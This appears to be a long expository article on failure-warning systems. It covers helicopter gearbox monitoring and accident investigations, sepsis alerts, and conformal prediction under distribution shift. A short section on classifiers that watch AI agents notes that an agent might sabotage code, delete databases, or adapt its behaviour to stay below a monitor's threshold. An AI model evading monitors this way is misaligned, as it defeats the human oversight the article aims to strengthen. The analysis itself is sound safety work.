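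By the cost formula, 24 false alerts for every true one are worthwhile on average if missing a case is more than 24 times as bad as checking a patient needlessly. That seems plausible when a check takes a minute and sepsis can kill, but the formula assumes that a true alert prevents the harm. If clinicians would have recognized sepsis in three out of four correctly flagged patients anyway, missing a case would have to be more than 96 times as bad. An AUROC is not enough to determine whether the alerts are worthwhile. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for sepsis, similarly says that hospitals also need the detection rate and the share of correct alerts at the threshold they will use.

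### Classifiers that watch AI systems

Developers can use a classifier to watch AI agents for serious misconduct, such as sabotaging the code they are working on. If such misconduct is very rare, the base-rate problem is more severe than for gearboxes. Suppose it occurs in one session in a million, and the classifier catches 95% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In ten million sessions, it would catch nine or ten of the ten cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 alarm in 1,050 would be real.

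Whether that is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. Suppose missed sabotage costs $10 million, a human review costs $20, and wrongly suspending the whole service costs $100,000. If each action would avert the loss, the formula justifies a review when the probability of sabotage is above 1 in 500,000, and a suspension when it is above about 1%. An alarm with a 1-in-1,050 chance of being real is well above the threshold for a review but below the threshold for a suspension. Helicopter operators make a similar distinction when they put a gearbox under close monitoring instead of removing it.

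An automatic suspension would need a much lower false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that it is no higher, developers would need about three million harmless sessions with no false alarms. Those sessions would also have to be independent, so near-copies of the same task could not be counted separately.

The detection rate is even harder to establish, since developers may have few or no real cases of misconduct. They can plant examples, much as engineers plant a known defect in a seeded-fault test. But Dempsey and colleagues warn that engineers can't validate how an indicator responds to a helicopter fault until that fault occurs on an aircraft. The problem could be worse for AI agents because, unlike a crack, an agent that could predict what the classifier flags might change its behavior to stay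 below the threshold.

Persistence rules are also riskier here. Running the same classifier three times on one session would mostly repeat its errors, and a second classifier helps only as much as its errors differ from the first's. Waiting for three suspicious actions could reduce false alarms, but an agent may need only one action to delete a database or leak a password.

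## Why can a correct warning fail to prevent an accident?

A correct warning prevents an accident only if it reaches someone who understands it, has the authority to act, and has enough time left to do so. If a monitor detected 95% of faults and each of these four conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the monitor would prevent only about 62% of the accidents (0.95 × 0.9⁴).

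### A failing bearing on an S-92A

On 28 December 2016, a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter lost control of its tail rotor while landing on a North Sea gas platform. Its vibration monitor had recorded the failing bearing the day before. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reconstructed the events in *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018).

Pilots turn this helicopter by changing the pitch of the tail rotor blades. A hydraulic servo changes the pitch by pushing and pulling a rotating shaft. The bearing that failed connects the shaft to the servo, which doesn't rotate. Software monitored the tail gearbox by comparing its high-frequency vibration with the helicopter's average. A ratio above 1.75 passed the alert limit and was called an exceedance.

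A single reading first exceeded the limit on 27 December, during the third flight of the day. The helicopter landed and took off twice more offshore before returning to Aberdeen. In the last hour the ratio reached about 17, nearly ten times the limit.

That evening a licensed engineer loaded the data into the ground software. The main program showed no exceedances, but it didn't cover this indicator. A separate tool did, but only as a graph that the engineer had to inspect by eye. The graph's time axis was automatically scaled to cover the 82 days since the gearbox's last maintenance, so the final hour took up about 0.05% of its width. The vertical axis had also stretched to fit the high readings, which moved the red limit line from its usual place near the top to near the bottom.

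The engineer noticed the line and suspected an exceedance. The engineer and a colleague tried several times to enlarge the graph but failed, possibly because the two programs worked differently. Dragging the mouse up and to the right zoomed in on the main program's graphs but zoomed out in the separate tool. The manual described only dragging down and to the right, which zoomed in on both.

The two engineers decided that the odd scale could be a software glitch. A police call about an attempted break-in at the first engineer's home had already interrupted the evening. The engineer still meant to mention the scale to a supervisor but forgot, and released the helicopter for flight. The AAIB concluded that if anyone had identified the exceedance, the operator would have replaced the bearing before the flight.

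The ground station automatically sent the data to the operator's specialists in Norway for a second check. They reviewed it the next morning, found the exceedances, and called Aberdeen at 13:11, more than four hours after the accident.

On the flight out that morning, the monitor took 12 more readings, and the last nine exceeded the threshold. The readings stayed on the helicopter's data card, which nobody was due to read until the return to Aberdeen. At 08:42, the helicopter swung 45° to the right as it lifted off from its first platform, even though the commander applied full left pedal. The commander landed, tried again and found that the controls responded normally. The pilots attributed the swing to the wind and flew on.

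Five minutes later, about four feet above the next helideck, the helicopter swung right again at up to 30° per second. The commander landed it hard, and it turned through 187° before it stopped near the edge. None of the 11 people aboard was injured. The AAIB found that if control had failed earlier in the flight, the helicopter would most likely have fallen into the sea.

The swing at the first platform was also a warning. The manufacturer later found that pilots very rarely use full pedal in flight, but had used it in each previous failure of this bearing. The pilots of G-WNSR didn't know this, and they had no access to the vibration readings that might have made them doubt that wind had caused the swing.

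### Four hours of warning

The helicopter ran for 5.0 hours between the first exceedance and the accident, about four of them in the air. UK guidance allowed up to 25 flying hours between downloads of vibration data, or 10 for an indicator under close monitoring. The operator had set a stricter limit of five.

Even a five-hour interval between downloads was too long to guarantee a warning. If a warning lasts *W* flying hours and downloads are *T* flying hours apart, the chance that someone reads the warning before the failure is *W*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1. This assumes that the first exceedance is equally likely at any point between two downloads, and that someone reads each download correctly at once.

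| Hours between downloads | With 4 hours of warning | With 16 hours of warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 100% |
| 10 | 40% | 100% |
| 25 | 16% | 64% |

Any delay in reading the data reduces *W* by the same amount. If the helicopter flies for two hours before anyone checks it, the 80% falls to 40%.

The 16-hour column comes from work the manufacturer did after the accident. Changing the alert limit would not have given an earlier warning on G-WNSR, but new algorithms and other indicators would have extended the warning to just over 16 flying hours. The manufacturer already knew about this failure when it developed them, so they may give less warning of a future failure.

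Two earlier accidents to EC225 Super Pumas, G-REDW and G-CHCN, also involved short warnings. An indicator could have revealed a failing gearbox shaft 4.62 and 4.75 flying hours ahead, but the operator reviewed it every 10 hours. In response, the manufacturer made the indicator visible in the cockpit.

The monitor also sampled its sensors in turn, and a full cycle in cruise took about eight minutes, so it used each sensor only about 2% of the time. It needed steady flight too, so it recorded nothing from the tail gearbox during the first swing or on the short flight that followed.

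### The dispute over alerts for crews

In March 2018 the AAIB recommended that European rules require near-real-time analysis of vibration data, so that crews would see any exceedance at least before take-off and after landing. The investigators said this would have given the crew of G-WNSR at least two chances to abandon the flight safely before a departure.

According to the flight record, the aircraft took off four times between the first exceedance and the final landing, not counting the failed attempt. An alert after the first exceedance would have reached the crew at the next landing, about 45 minutes later. But that exceedance was a single reading, and a persistence rule meant to reduce false alarms might have delayed the alert until the flight home.

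The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considered the question for several years, then declined to impose the requirement. The AAIB's *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR*, updated in January 2026, records the exchange and the reasons on both sides.

EASA's main argument is that it is very difficult to show that a vibration monitor is capable and reliable enough to justify an in-flight alert to land immediately, an action that can itself have hazardous or catastrophic results. Over the North Sea, a pilot who obeyed a false alarm might have to ditch a sound helicopter. EASA holds that manufacturers should instead use robust mechanical design to prevent any failure that would require such action.

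EASA allows cockpit alerts that call for milder responses, such as reducing power, watching other instruments or landing as soon as practicable. Its amended guidance lets manufacturers decide whether to offer them, depending on the type of failure and what customers need. The rulemaking group consisted of EASA and all the manufacturers of large helicopters under these rules. It judged a general requirement for cockpit alerts, whether before take-off, in flight or after landing, "not justified and potentially counterproductive."

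The AAIB rated EASA's reply "Not Adequate." It accepted that in-flight alerts are difficult, and said it had left them out of the recommendation for that reason. A crew alerted on a helideck doesn't have to take drastic action in the air. EASA had not required near-real-time analysis or an alert on the ground, and had not proposed another way to address the problem. The AAIB closed the recommendation because it expected no further action.

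Judging by the published reasons, the AAIB has the stronger case. EASA explains in detail why an order to land immediately is dangerous, but it gives no comparable explanation for alerts on the ground. Its reliance on design is also a weak answer to this accident. After an earlier bearing failure, engineers had expected the servo to break at a point that would leave it in a relatively safe condition, but on G-WNSR it broke somewhere else.

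Another tail rotor bearing, officially a critical part, failed on a Leonardo AW139 in 2022. A maintenance check after a flight revealed the damage, and the AAIB concluded that continued flying would probably have led to a loss of control.

There is still a reasonable case for caution about ground alerts. After the G-WNSR accident, operators worldwide checked their S-92As, and by April 2017 they had removed 19 of the shafts that contain this bearing, ten of them because the vibration ratio exceeded 1.75. The manufacturer found unusual wear in only one of the 19 bearings, so at least nine of those ten alerts were for bearings without unusual wear. On a remote platform, each such alert could strand a helicopter and its passengers. That is far less serious than a ditching, but a crew that had often been stranded unnecessarily might also start to distrust the alerts.

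The AAIB had also asked EASA to commission research into more frequent vibration readings. EASA first agreed, then declined in December 2025, arguing that modern monitors already complete a cycle within a few minutes and that the real obstacle is the need for steady flight. This time the AAIB accepted the reply as adequate.

### Two Super Pumas with little or no warning

Delivering warnings faster helps only if the monitoring system produces a warning. On 1 April 2009, the main gearbox of a Super Puma registered G-REDL broke apart over the North Sea, and all 16 people aboard died. In *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma*, Jarvis and Sleight (2011) traced the failure to a fatigue crack in a planet gear, one of a ring of gears that turn around a central one. Vibration monitoring did not detect the crack. Even the learned anomaly detector that GE Aviation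 had built for the UK regulator found nothing when its developers later ran it on the data.

This was probably a limit of the sensors more than of the analysis. Bearings produce weak, high-frequency vibration that fades with distance, and those inside planet gears also move around the gearbox as they turn. The manufacturer relied mainly on detecting metal shed by damaged gears. In every recorded case of surface damage to these gear bearings between the accident and August 2010, metal debris revealed damage that did not show up in the vibration data.

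G-REDL did give one such warning. On 25 March, 36 flying hours before the accident, an engineer found a metal particle less than 3 millimeters long on a magnetic detector in the part of the gearbox that held the planet gears. The particle had come from the gear that later failed.

The monitor had already logged 667 detections of metal the day before. The data card had not closed properly, so the ground station displayed no alert and nobody saw the detections. The investigators never established why there were so many, and they doubted the manufacturer's suggestion that a loose chip had repeatedly touched the detector.

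The operator planned to replace the gearbox because of the particle, and its engineers telephoned the manufacturer. The manufacturer's specialist understood from the call that the particles had come from a different part of the gearbox. Neither side put the details in writing or used the standard form. The specialist then emailed to recommend a procedure for classifying particles. The operator's engineers followed its written descriptions and mistook the gear steel for silver or cadmium plating, which the procedure listed as unimportant, so they canceled the replacement.

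Correctly identifying the particle might not have saved the helicopter. For a single steel particle of that size, the manual required only close monitoring for 25 flying hours. The operator checked the detectors for longer than that and found nothing more. The engineers missed a better opportunity when they skipped the step of opening the planet-gear module and looking for debris on a set of internal magnets. Jarvis and Sleight say this might have revealed more particles. Designers had added the magnets to keep debris out of the rest of the gearbox, but the magnets also made metal less likely to reach the other detectors.

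The monitor recorded metal again on the last flight, three minutes before the oil pressure fell, but this helicopter model had no cockpit display to show this. Seconds before the first cockpit warning, the co-pilot radioed the operator that the helicopter was serviceable. An in-flight alert about the metal could have helped only if the crew had ditched almost at once because of one indicator, in a helicopter that seemed to be working normally. EASA's objection to in-flight alerts is strongest in cases like this.

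Plentiful warnings can fail in the same way. In 1980, an earlier Puma crashed in Brunei after a similar gear failure, and all 12 people aboard died. The gearbox had been shedding large amounts of metal for six weeks, but maintenance staff had misread the permitted amount because they misunderstood an unfamiliar metric term.

On 29 April 2016, an EC225 Super Puma registered LN-OJF lost its main rotor near Turøy in Norway, and all 13 people aboard died. A planet gear had again failed from fatigue. The cracks began at slight surface damage and grew undetected beneath the surface, according to the Norwegian accident investigators' summary, *Rapport om luftfartsulykke nær Turøy, Øygarden kommune i Hordaland 29. april 2016* (Havarikommisjonen, 2018). The investigators ruled out a maintenance error by the operator.

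Flight Safety Australia's *Planet gears implicated in Norway helicopter crash* reports that the vibration monitor was working properly and had found no anomalies. Inspections had found no debris since the gearbox was installed that January. AIBN's *The Helicopter Accident at Turøy* (2016) had already reported that existing warning systems were unlikely to detect a fracture that spread in this way. More frequent downloads, a clearer graph or an alert before take-off would have made no difference, because the monitoring data would still have shown no fault.

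| | G-WNSR | G-REDL | LN-OJF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Vibration, about 4 flying hours ahead | One particle, 36 flying hours ahead | None |
| Delivery | Graph without an alert; later readings stayed aboard | First day's detections not displayed; particle found by hand | – |
| Understanding | Possible software glitch | Harmless plating | – |
| Authority | Engineer could withhold release | Operator could replace the gearbox | – |
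| Time | Enough overnight | Enough for days | – |

### People who oversee AI systems

An AI agent can do damage much faster than a bearing can fail, so the review interval matters even more. If an agent's first suspicious action comes ten minutes before serious harm and people review its logs once a day, the same *W*/*T* calculation gives them about a 0.7% chance of looking in time. A better classifier for marking suspicious actions would not change this chance.

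Developers can often avoid this problem by having software pause the agent before any action that can't be undone, such as deleting a database. The pause is like an alert before take-off, because waiting is usually safe at that point. Pausing is less suitable when the agent is already controlling something that can't safely stop, such as a chemical process. An unnecessary shutdown might then cause harm, and EASA has the same concern about ordering a pilot to land.

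After a pause, a person still has to decide whether to continue. A reviewer who sees only an unusual score could explain it away, as the two engineers did with the red line. It would probably help to show the reviewer which action triggered the warning, how often similar warnings have been correct, and what to do next. The reviewer also needs the authority to keep the agent stopped, and a written record that the next shift will see, so that passing on the warning doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

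These accidents can't show how often people disregard correct warnings, because investigators mostly study the cases that went wrong. Studies that replay past records don't settle the question either. In the intensive-care study by Yang and colleagues, physicians judged most of the selected alerts well timed, but no patient's treatment depended on their response. In a direct test, researchers would give randomly chosen reviewers the same AI outputs with different forms of warning. The outputs would contain known errors at a realistically low rate, and the researchers would measure how many correct warnings and how many false ones led to timely action.

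## What happens to calibration when operating conditions change?

A conformal interval has its stated coverage only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, and for machines in service they often don't. A wind farm may have an unusually stormy winter, or an airline may move its engines to dustier routes. Both are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model's data were collected and those in which the model is used.

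Prediction intervals can lose much of their coverage when operating conditions change. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 ways of computing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. When the test cases came from the same conditions as the training cases, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. When the test conditions were rare or absent in the training data, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval.

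### Which changes show in the inputs

| Change | Example | Can a monitor notice it from the inputs alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Load or environment | Stronger winds than in the training records | Usually, if the inputs include the load or its effects |
| New fault type | Fan wear in a fleet that had only shown compressor wear | Sometimes, but the readings can overlap |
| Sensor drift | An aging sensor that reads a little low | A sudden jump, yes; slow drift can look like a change in the machine |
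| Population of units | Bearings from another supplier | Only if the difference affects the recorded inputs |

In the simplest case, the mix of inputs changes but a given input still implies the same range of outcomes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this covariate shift. A monitor that compares new inputs with old ones can detect it, but not a change in what familiar inputs imply.

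Lawal and colleagues studied how calibration changed over a winter for a low-cost air-quality sensor beside an Italian road. Their models estimated carbon monoxide levels from the sensor's readings, and a certified instrument next to it supplied the true values. They trained the models on data from before 1 December 2004 and tested them on later hours. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range, but winter weather and sensor aging had changed how the readings related to the gas. Before December, the prediction intervals from four methods contained the true value in 93% to 97% of held-out hours. From December to March, this monthly coverage was 86% to 93% for one conformal method and 69% to 74% for a Gaussian process. The drop came with the season, so there was no sign of it in the earlier months.

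Coverage fell even further when the shift was visible in the inputs. It averaged 46% on the five datasets where the test inputs lay beyond the training range, compared with 81% on the two where the inputs were familiar but their relationship to the output had changed. In one of the five, the models predicted the heating needs of buildings with more window area than any in the training data. Models built from decision trees give the same prediction for every input beyond the edge of their training data, and their 95% intervals covered only 2% to 4% of the true values. By contrast, on data from a ship's turbine, one version of a Gaussian process produced intervals that covered every true value but were twice as wide as the full range of the quantity it was predicting.

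A change in population can harm calibration just as much. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports tests of 90% intervals for the strength of steel on several kinds of held-out data. Coverage ranged from 91% down to 37.6%, with the lowest figure occurring when the researchers held out an entire data source. The average width varied only from 357 to 412 megapascals across these tests, so an engineer could hardly have spotted the failure from the widths.

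Detecting a shift also doesn't show how much it has reduced coverage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain classification tasks into the first months of COVID-19. Standard detectors found a shift in all eight. The loss of coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%, and its correlation with the detectors' readings was at most 0.19.

### Compressor-fault models on engines with fan faults

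Salinas-Camus and colleagues tested their three turbofan models on a new fault type. They trained the models on FD001, where every engine develops a compressor fault, and tested them on FD003, where engines can also develop a fan fault. The operating condition was the same in both datasets.

| Model | Typical error (cycles) | Coverage of 95% intervals | Approximate width (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
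| LSTM | 38 → 94 | 33% → 26% | 35 → 65 |
| Semi-Markov model | 34 → 82 | 97% → 82% | 160 → 400 |
| Particle filter | 24 → 110 | 17% → 8% | 20 → 25 |

The widths are again rough conversions from the weighted spread of uncertainty, which also rises when engines last longer, even if the intervals stay the same. FD003 engines last about 247 cycles on average, compared with 206 in FD001. The published increases of 115% to 283% therefore overstate the widening, but the intervals did widen.

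When operating conditions changed, the models' prediction intervals didn't widen enough. The particle filter's error more than quadrupled while its intervals grew by perhaps a third. The semi-Markov model's intervals became wider than an average engine's entire life and still missed 18% of the true values. If its errors had been normally distributed, intervals that wide would have missed only 1% or 2%. The misses probably came from engines on which the model was badly wrong, since the standard deviation of its error across engines rose from 9 to 52 cycles.

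Lawal and colleagues got much better coverage with the same two sets of engines. Their split conformal intervals still covered 94% of the true values on the engines with fan faults. One reason is that they capped remaining useful life (RUL) at 125 cycles, as Sharma did, which hid the unusually long lives of some of the new engines. They also used 14 sensors instead of one. But the intervals were not very informative, because on familiar engines they were about 80 cycles wide on a scale that ended at 125. A capped model can warn of near-term failures, but it isn't much help for planning maintenance 200 cycles ahead.

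Salinas-Camus and colleagues also added random noise to the sensor readings. The LSTM's coverage fell from 33% to 24%, the semi-Markov model's from 97% to 92%, and the particle filter's from 17% to 16%. The particle filter's error nearly tripled, but its coverage was already too low to fall much further. Because the researchers added noise to both the training and test data, the experiment shows how the models perform with a poor sensor, not with a good sensor that deteriorates in service. The second case could well be worse because the model would have learned from clean readings.

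### Making new conditions look like old ones

One remedy is to remove the effect of the operating condition before the model sees the data. Engineers replace each reading *x* with

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of past readings in the same condition. A vibration level of 3 stands out at light load if readings there average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. It doesn't stand out at heavy load if readings there average 2.8. This works only for conditions that the records include, and only if the condition shifts or rescales the readings without changing how damage develops.

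*When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* (Mousaei Shir-Mohammad, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) normalized bearing data in this way. The training data included all three combinations of speed and load, and the model predicted the condition of bearings it had not seen with an *R*² of 0.96. (A perfect model scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.) In an exploratory test on another dataset, models trained on some runs and tested on a run with a different fault had an average *R*² of −2.30, so their squared error was more than three times that of guessing the average. Every run in that dataset used the same speed and load, so there were no differences in operating conditions for the normalization to correct.

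Domain adaptation changes the model instead of the readings. *Conformalized Transfer Learning for Li-ion Battery State of Health Forecasting* (Filgueira da Silva, Ozkan and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on simulated battery cells to predict their state of health one step ahead, then applied it to simulated cells with different electrodes and charging rates. Training penalized differences between the network's internal representations of the old and new cells. This penalty uses only the new cells' inputs, so the method needed few labels for them. The typical error on the new cells fell from 1.64% to 0.78%, while ordinary retraining on the few available labels reduced it only to 1.59%. The method assumes that cells with similar representations will age in similar ways. If the new cells had a different failure mechanism, forcing the representations together could hide it.

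The adapted network's conformal intervals, calibrated on the old type of cell with a 90% target, covered 98.8% of the true values for the new cells. They were wider than necessary, and this coverage was not guaranteed because the two groups of cells are not exchangeable. The width is also puzzling. The network's typical error on old-type cells was only 0.085%, so at least 90% of those errors must have been below about 0.27%, yet the intervals extended 2.04% either way. The calibration errors may have come from harder cells or from a different calculation. Intervals of 0.27% either way would have covered only about a quarter of the new values if the errors followed a bell curve.

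A third remedy is to update the model from the unit's own history, as the semi-Markov model does. Salinas-Camus and colleagues found that its predictions for the new engines improved after they moved from one stage of damage to the next. The LSTM has no similar mechanism. Updating assumes that an engine's past pace of degradation helps predict its future pace. It can't help before the first transition, and it could mislead if a new fault starts slowly and then accelerates.

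### Weighted conformal prediction

If only the mix of inputs has changed, engineers can correct the intervals by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) sets the weight of each case in proportion to

*w*(*x*) = probability of input *x* in service / probability of *x* in the calibration data

Suppose an airline has 100 calibration engines, 80 on short routes and 20 on long ones. The prediction errors are all under 10 cycles for the short routes and run from 11 to 30 cycles, in steps of one, for the long routes. For 90% coverage, the ordinary method uses the 91st smallest error, 21 cycles. If the airline then moves to 80% long routes, coverage falls to about 62%.

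The weighted method gives each short-route case a weight of 20%/80%, or 0.25, and each long-route case a weight of 80%/20%, or 4. These weights add up to 100, and a new long-route engine adds its own weight of 4. Engineers then go through the errors from smallest to largest, adding up their weights until the total reaches 90% of 104. That happens at an error of 29 cycles, and coverage returns to about 92%.

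After the correction, the 100 engines provide about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones, as measured by the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². If the new case's own weight is more than a tenth of the total, no recorded error is large enough for 90% coverage, so the interval becomes infinite and the method gives no useful prediction.

Lawal and colleagues found that the method often gave no interval. On the five datasets where the test inputs lay beyond the training range, it gave none for 98% of cases. This was appropriate, since the calibration data contained no information about such inputs. The few intervals it did give could still be wrong. For concrete older than any in the training data, it gave intervals for 3% of cases, and only 67% of those contained the true value. Under milder shifts, it gave no interval mainly when the effective sample size was a few tens or less.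 Exact weights didn't help, so the missing intervals were due to a shortage of similar cases, not errors in estimating the weights.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, point out that weighting requires the relationship between inputs and outcomes to stay the same. It therefore can't correct for an aging sensor or a new fault that produces familiar readings. On the fan-fault engines, the method gave predictions for 63% of cases, and 97% of those predictions covered the true outcome, but no theorem guaranteed that result.

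When operating conditions drift gradually, engineers can give more weight to recent errors. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) notes that the resulting bound on coverage depends on the size of the drift, which operators usually don't know.

### Adaptive conformal inference and late outcomes

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method that doesn't need to know what kind of shift has occurred. It widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them after a hit. Let *α* be the target miss rate, such as 0.1 for 90% intervals, and let *α*ₜ be the setting in use at time *t*. A smaller *α*ₜ gives a wider interval. After each outcome, the update is

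*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and *γ* is the step size. With *γ* = 0.005, the value they used, a miss lowers the setting from 0.1 to 0.0955 and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the setting is stable only when the intervals miss 10% of the time.

Whatever happens to the data, the average miss rate over *T* outcomes differs from the target by at most

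(max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*) / (*Tγ*)

For these values the bound is 181/*T*. It guarantees coverage to within one percentage point only after 18,100 outcomes, and it guarantees nothing after 100. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-market volatility, where each forecast can soon be checked and the record covers thousands of days. A fleet with 20 failures a year, each counted as one outcome, would take about 900 years to reach 18,100. The bound describes the worst case, and the method often adapts much faster, but good average coverage doesn't rule out a run of misses just after a change.

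A larger step size *γ* speeds up learning but reduces stability. With *γ* = 0.1, two misses in a row would lower the setting from 0.1 to −0.08, and the next interval would be infinite.

The method also needs prompt feedback. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, studied forecasts whose outcomes arrive *τ* steps late. The updates then split into *τ* separate sequences, each learning from only one outcome in *τ*. With the same settings as above, the bound becomes 181*τ*/*T*, so a delay of 40 steps makes it 40 times looser. In their simulations, the practical harm depended partly on whether past errors were still informative when the outcome arrived. A delay can also cause overcorrection, because several more predictions may go out before anyone can see the effect of the last update (*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*,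 2026).

Engineers can't confirm that a forecast interval contained an engine's true remaining life until the engine fails. If the engine has 150 cycles left, they have to wait 150 cycles, and the result can only improve forecasts for other engines. Many failure times are never observed because crews replace the part first.

According to *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a guarantee of this general kind can hold despite late labels if the delay is unrelated to the outcomes, but in an RUL forecast the delay is the outcome being predicted. The first labels come from the engines that fail soonest, so the early feedback from a new fleet comes mostly from short-lived engines. An adaptive method would adjust to those before it had any evidence from the durable ones.

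### Classifiers and language models

Ovadia and colleagues had already studied this problem in machine learning in 2019, when they tested how well classifiers estimated their own uncertainty on artificially corrupted data. Lawal and colleagues cite that study when they call deep ensembles a strong baseline. In Lawal and colleagues' tests, ensemble coverage averaged 96% under familiar conditions and 60% under the most severe shifts. But the intervals still tended to be wider where the errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. An ensemble may therefore still help an engineer choose which predictions to check in unfamiliar conditions, even when its stated probabilities are wrong.

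There is less evidence for language models. *C-GRPO* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, trained and calibrated on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The researchers set a target of 88% coverage and tested the model on other question sets, including the difficult science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Coverage stayed above the theoretical lower bound, but this is a weak test because the bound is roughly the target minus the distance between the old and new question distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.5, the model could satisfy the bound by covering only 38% of cases.

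People can often check a language model's answer immediately, which is an advantage over predictions about gearboxes. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to maintain coverage even if no one ever finds out whether the predictions acted on were correct. At random moments, the method obtains the right answer instead of making a prediction. It does this in *T*^(−1/3) of *T* cases, or 10% of 1,000 and 1% of a million, and the possible shortfall in coverage shrinks at the same rate. One intended use is an inexpensive safety monitor that passes some inputs to a person or a stronger model.

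Helicopter operators could similarly open a random sample of gearboxes. They would learn how many had cracks, but not when each would have failed. The method therefore works better for a question such as "is this output harmful?" than for an RUL forecast.

### Operating envelopes and cautious defaults

Lawal and colleagues conclude that no method can guarantee coverage beyond the conditions in its data. Extra assurance has to come from known physics, new measurements or a decision not to predict. They also found that tuning a model on old data doesn't prepare it for severe shifts. Improvements on the old data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements in the new conditions.

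The most transferable practice is probably to state an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which developers have checked the forecasts. For a bearing monitor, it could specify ranges of speed, load and temperature, the bearing types, the known faults, and the time since the sensor's last calibration. It should include conditions that are not inputs to the model. A rule that limited the air-quality model to the seasons in its calibration record would have flagged 1 December, even though the readings looked normal. The envelope should also cover combinations, since developers may have checked the forecasts on cold days and under heavy loads, but never under both together.

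Operators then have to detect departures from the envelope. Input checks catch some, and outcomes can reveal others. *SteelAgent* suggests tracking coverage over recent cases once the true values are known. Suppose an operator investigates whenever 90% intervals miss at least five of the last 20 independent outcomes. If coverage is still 90%, a given set of 20 has about a 4% chance of triggering an investigation. If coverage has fallen to 37.6%, as it did for the unfamiliar steel, an investigation is almost certain. A fall to 80% would trigger one only about 37% of the time, so operators need much longer records to detect small losses reliably.

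The operator needs a fallback when conditions fall outside the envelope. Lawal and colleagues list four: a conservative default, an added engineering margin, a human review and a new measurement. For a gearbox, the default could be a fixed inspection schedule, but that schedule has to be safe in the new conditions. Salinas-Camus and colleagues note that a schedule set at the design stage may no longer apply if the machine is used differently. If heavier loads make cracks grow twice as fast, an inspection interval that was safe before may be too long.

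Developers of language models and AI agents can adopt all three practices, but an envelope is harder to define for these systems. Developers can list the languages, tools and types of task they tested. They should also list the model version, because a new version can make different errors on the same inputs. But a task may be unfamiliar even when the request is worded familiarly, much as the winter readings looked like the autumn ones. An agent's cautious default could again be to pause for human review, but that is practical only if most tasks fall inside the envelope. Lawal and colleagues' weighted method made no prediction in 85% of cases under severe shifts, and an agent that stopped that often would leave most of the work to its reviewers.

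## How can a predictor be validated when the failures it predicts are prevented?

Developers can include a condition in an operating envelope only after checking forecasts made in that condition. A failure forecast is hard to check when maintenance crews keep preventing failures. Saxena and colleagues call this the paradox of prognostics. Once an operator acts on a prediction, nobody can find out whether it was right, but the machine may fail if the operator ignores it.

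Maintenance also changes the lifespan that engineers wanted to measure. Suppose a forecaster predicts that an engine will fail after 50 more flights, and mechanics overhaul it after 30. If the engine then runs for another 500 flights, engineers don't know whether it would have failed at 50 without the overhaul.

Engineers can build some predictors, such as Bayesian filters, without run-to-failure data. Salinas-Camus and colleagues count this as a strength of the filters, but engineers still need failures to check what the filters predict.

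### Parts removed before they fail

A record that stops before the part fails is called censored. It shows only that the part lasted at least until the record ended. Dropping these records can cause a large error.

Suppose 1,000 identical parts have a constant failure rate and a mean life of 1,000 hours, and the operator replaces every part that reaches 500 hours. About 393 parts will fail before then, and crews will remove the other 607 in working order. The failed parts will have lasted only 229 hours on average, so an engineer who drops the censored records (those of the parts removed before failure) will underestimate the mean life by more than three-quarters. Counting the removals as failures gives 393 hours, which is also far too low. The correct estimate for a constant failure rate is the total running time of all the parts divided by the number of failures, or about 393,000 / 393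 = 1,000 hours.

This calculation assumes that the removals were unrelated to the condition of the parts, which is true of removals at a fixed 500-hour limit but not of those prompted by a monitor. Suppose a monitor leads crews to remove 300 of the 393 failing parts just before they fail. The running time hardly changes, but only 93 failures remain, so the estimated mean life rises to about 4,200 hours. An operator could wrongly conclude that the parts are too reliable to need a monitor.

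Censored records, which cover parts removed before they failed, can still show that a forecast was too early. If a forecaster predicts that a bearing will fail after 50 hours and crews remove it in working order after 200, the forecast was at least 150 hours too early. Forecasts that are too late are more dangerous, but censored records can't reveal them, because the part would have to fail before the predicted time.

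### Substitutes for failures in service

Engineers can run parts to failure on a test rig, where a failure harms nobody. Saxena and colleagues describe three weaknesses of this approach. Results from a rig are hard to extend to real-time forecasts on a working machine. Engineers often have to remove the part to measure the damage, and reassembly can change how long the part lasts. The tests are also too slow and expensive to repeat often enough for every component and type of fault.

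A seeded-fault test saves time because engineers start with a known defect, but the readings may differ from those on an aircraft. *Validation of Helicopter Gear Condition Indicators Using Seeded Fault Tests* (Dempsey and Brandon, 2013) cites a study of damaged oil cooler bearings from two Black Hawk helicopters. The same vibration indicator responded differently to the damage on the helicopter and on the test stand.

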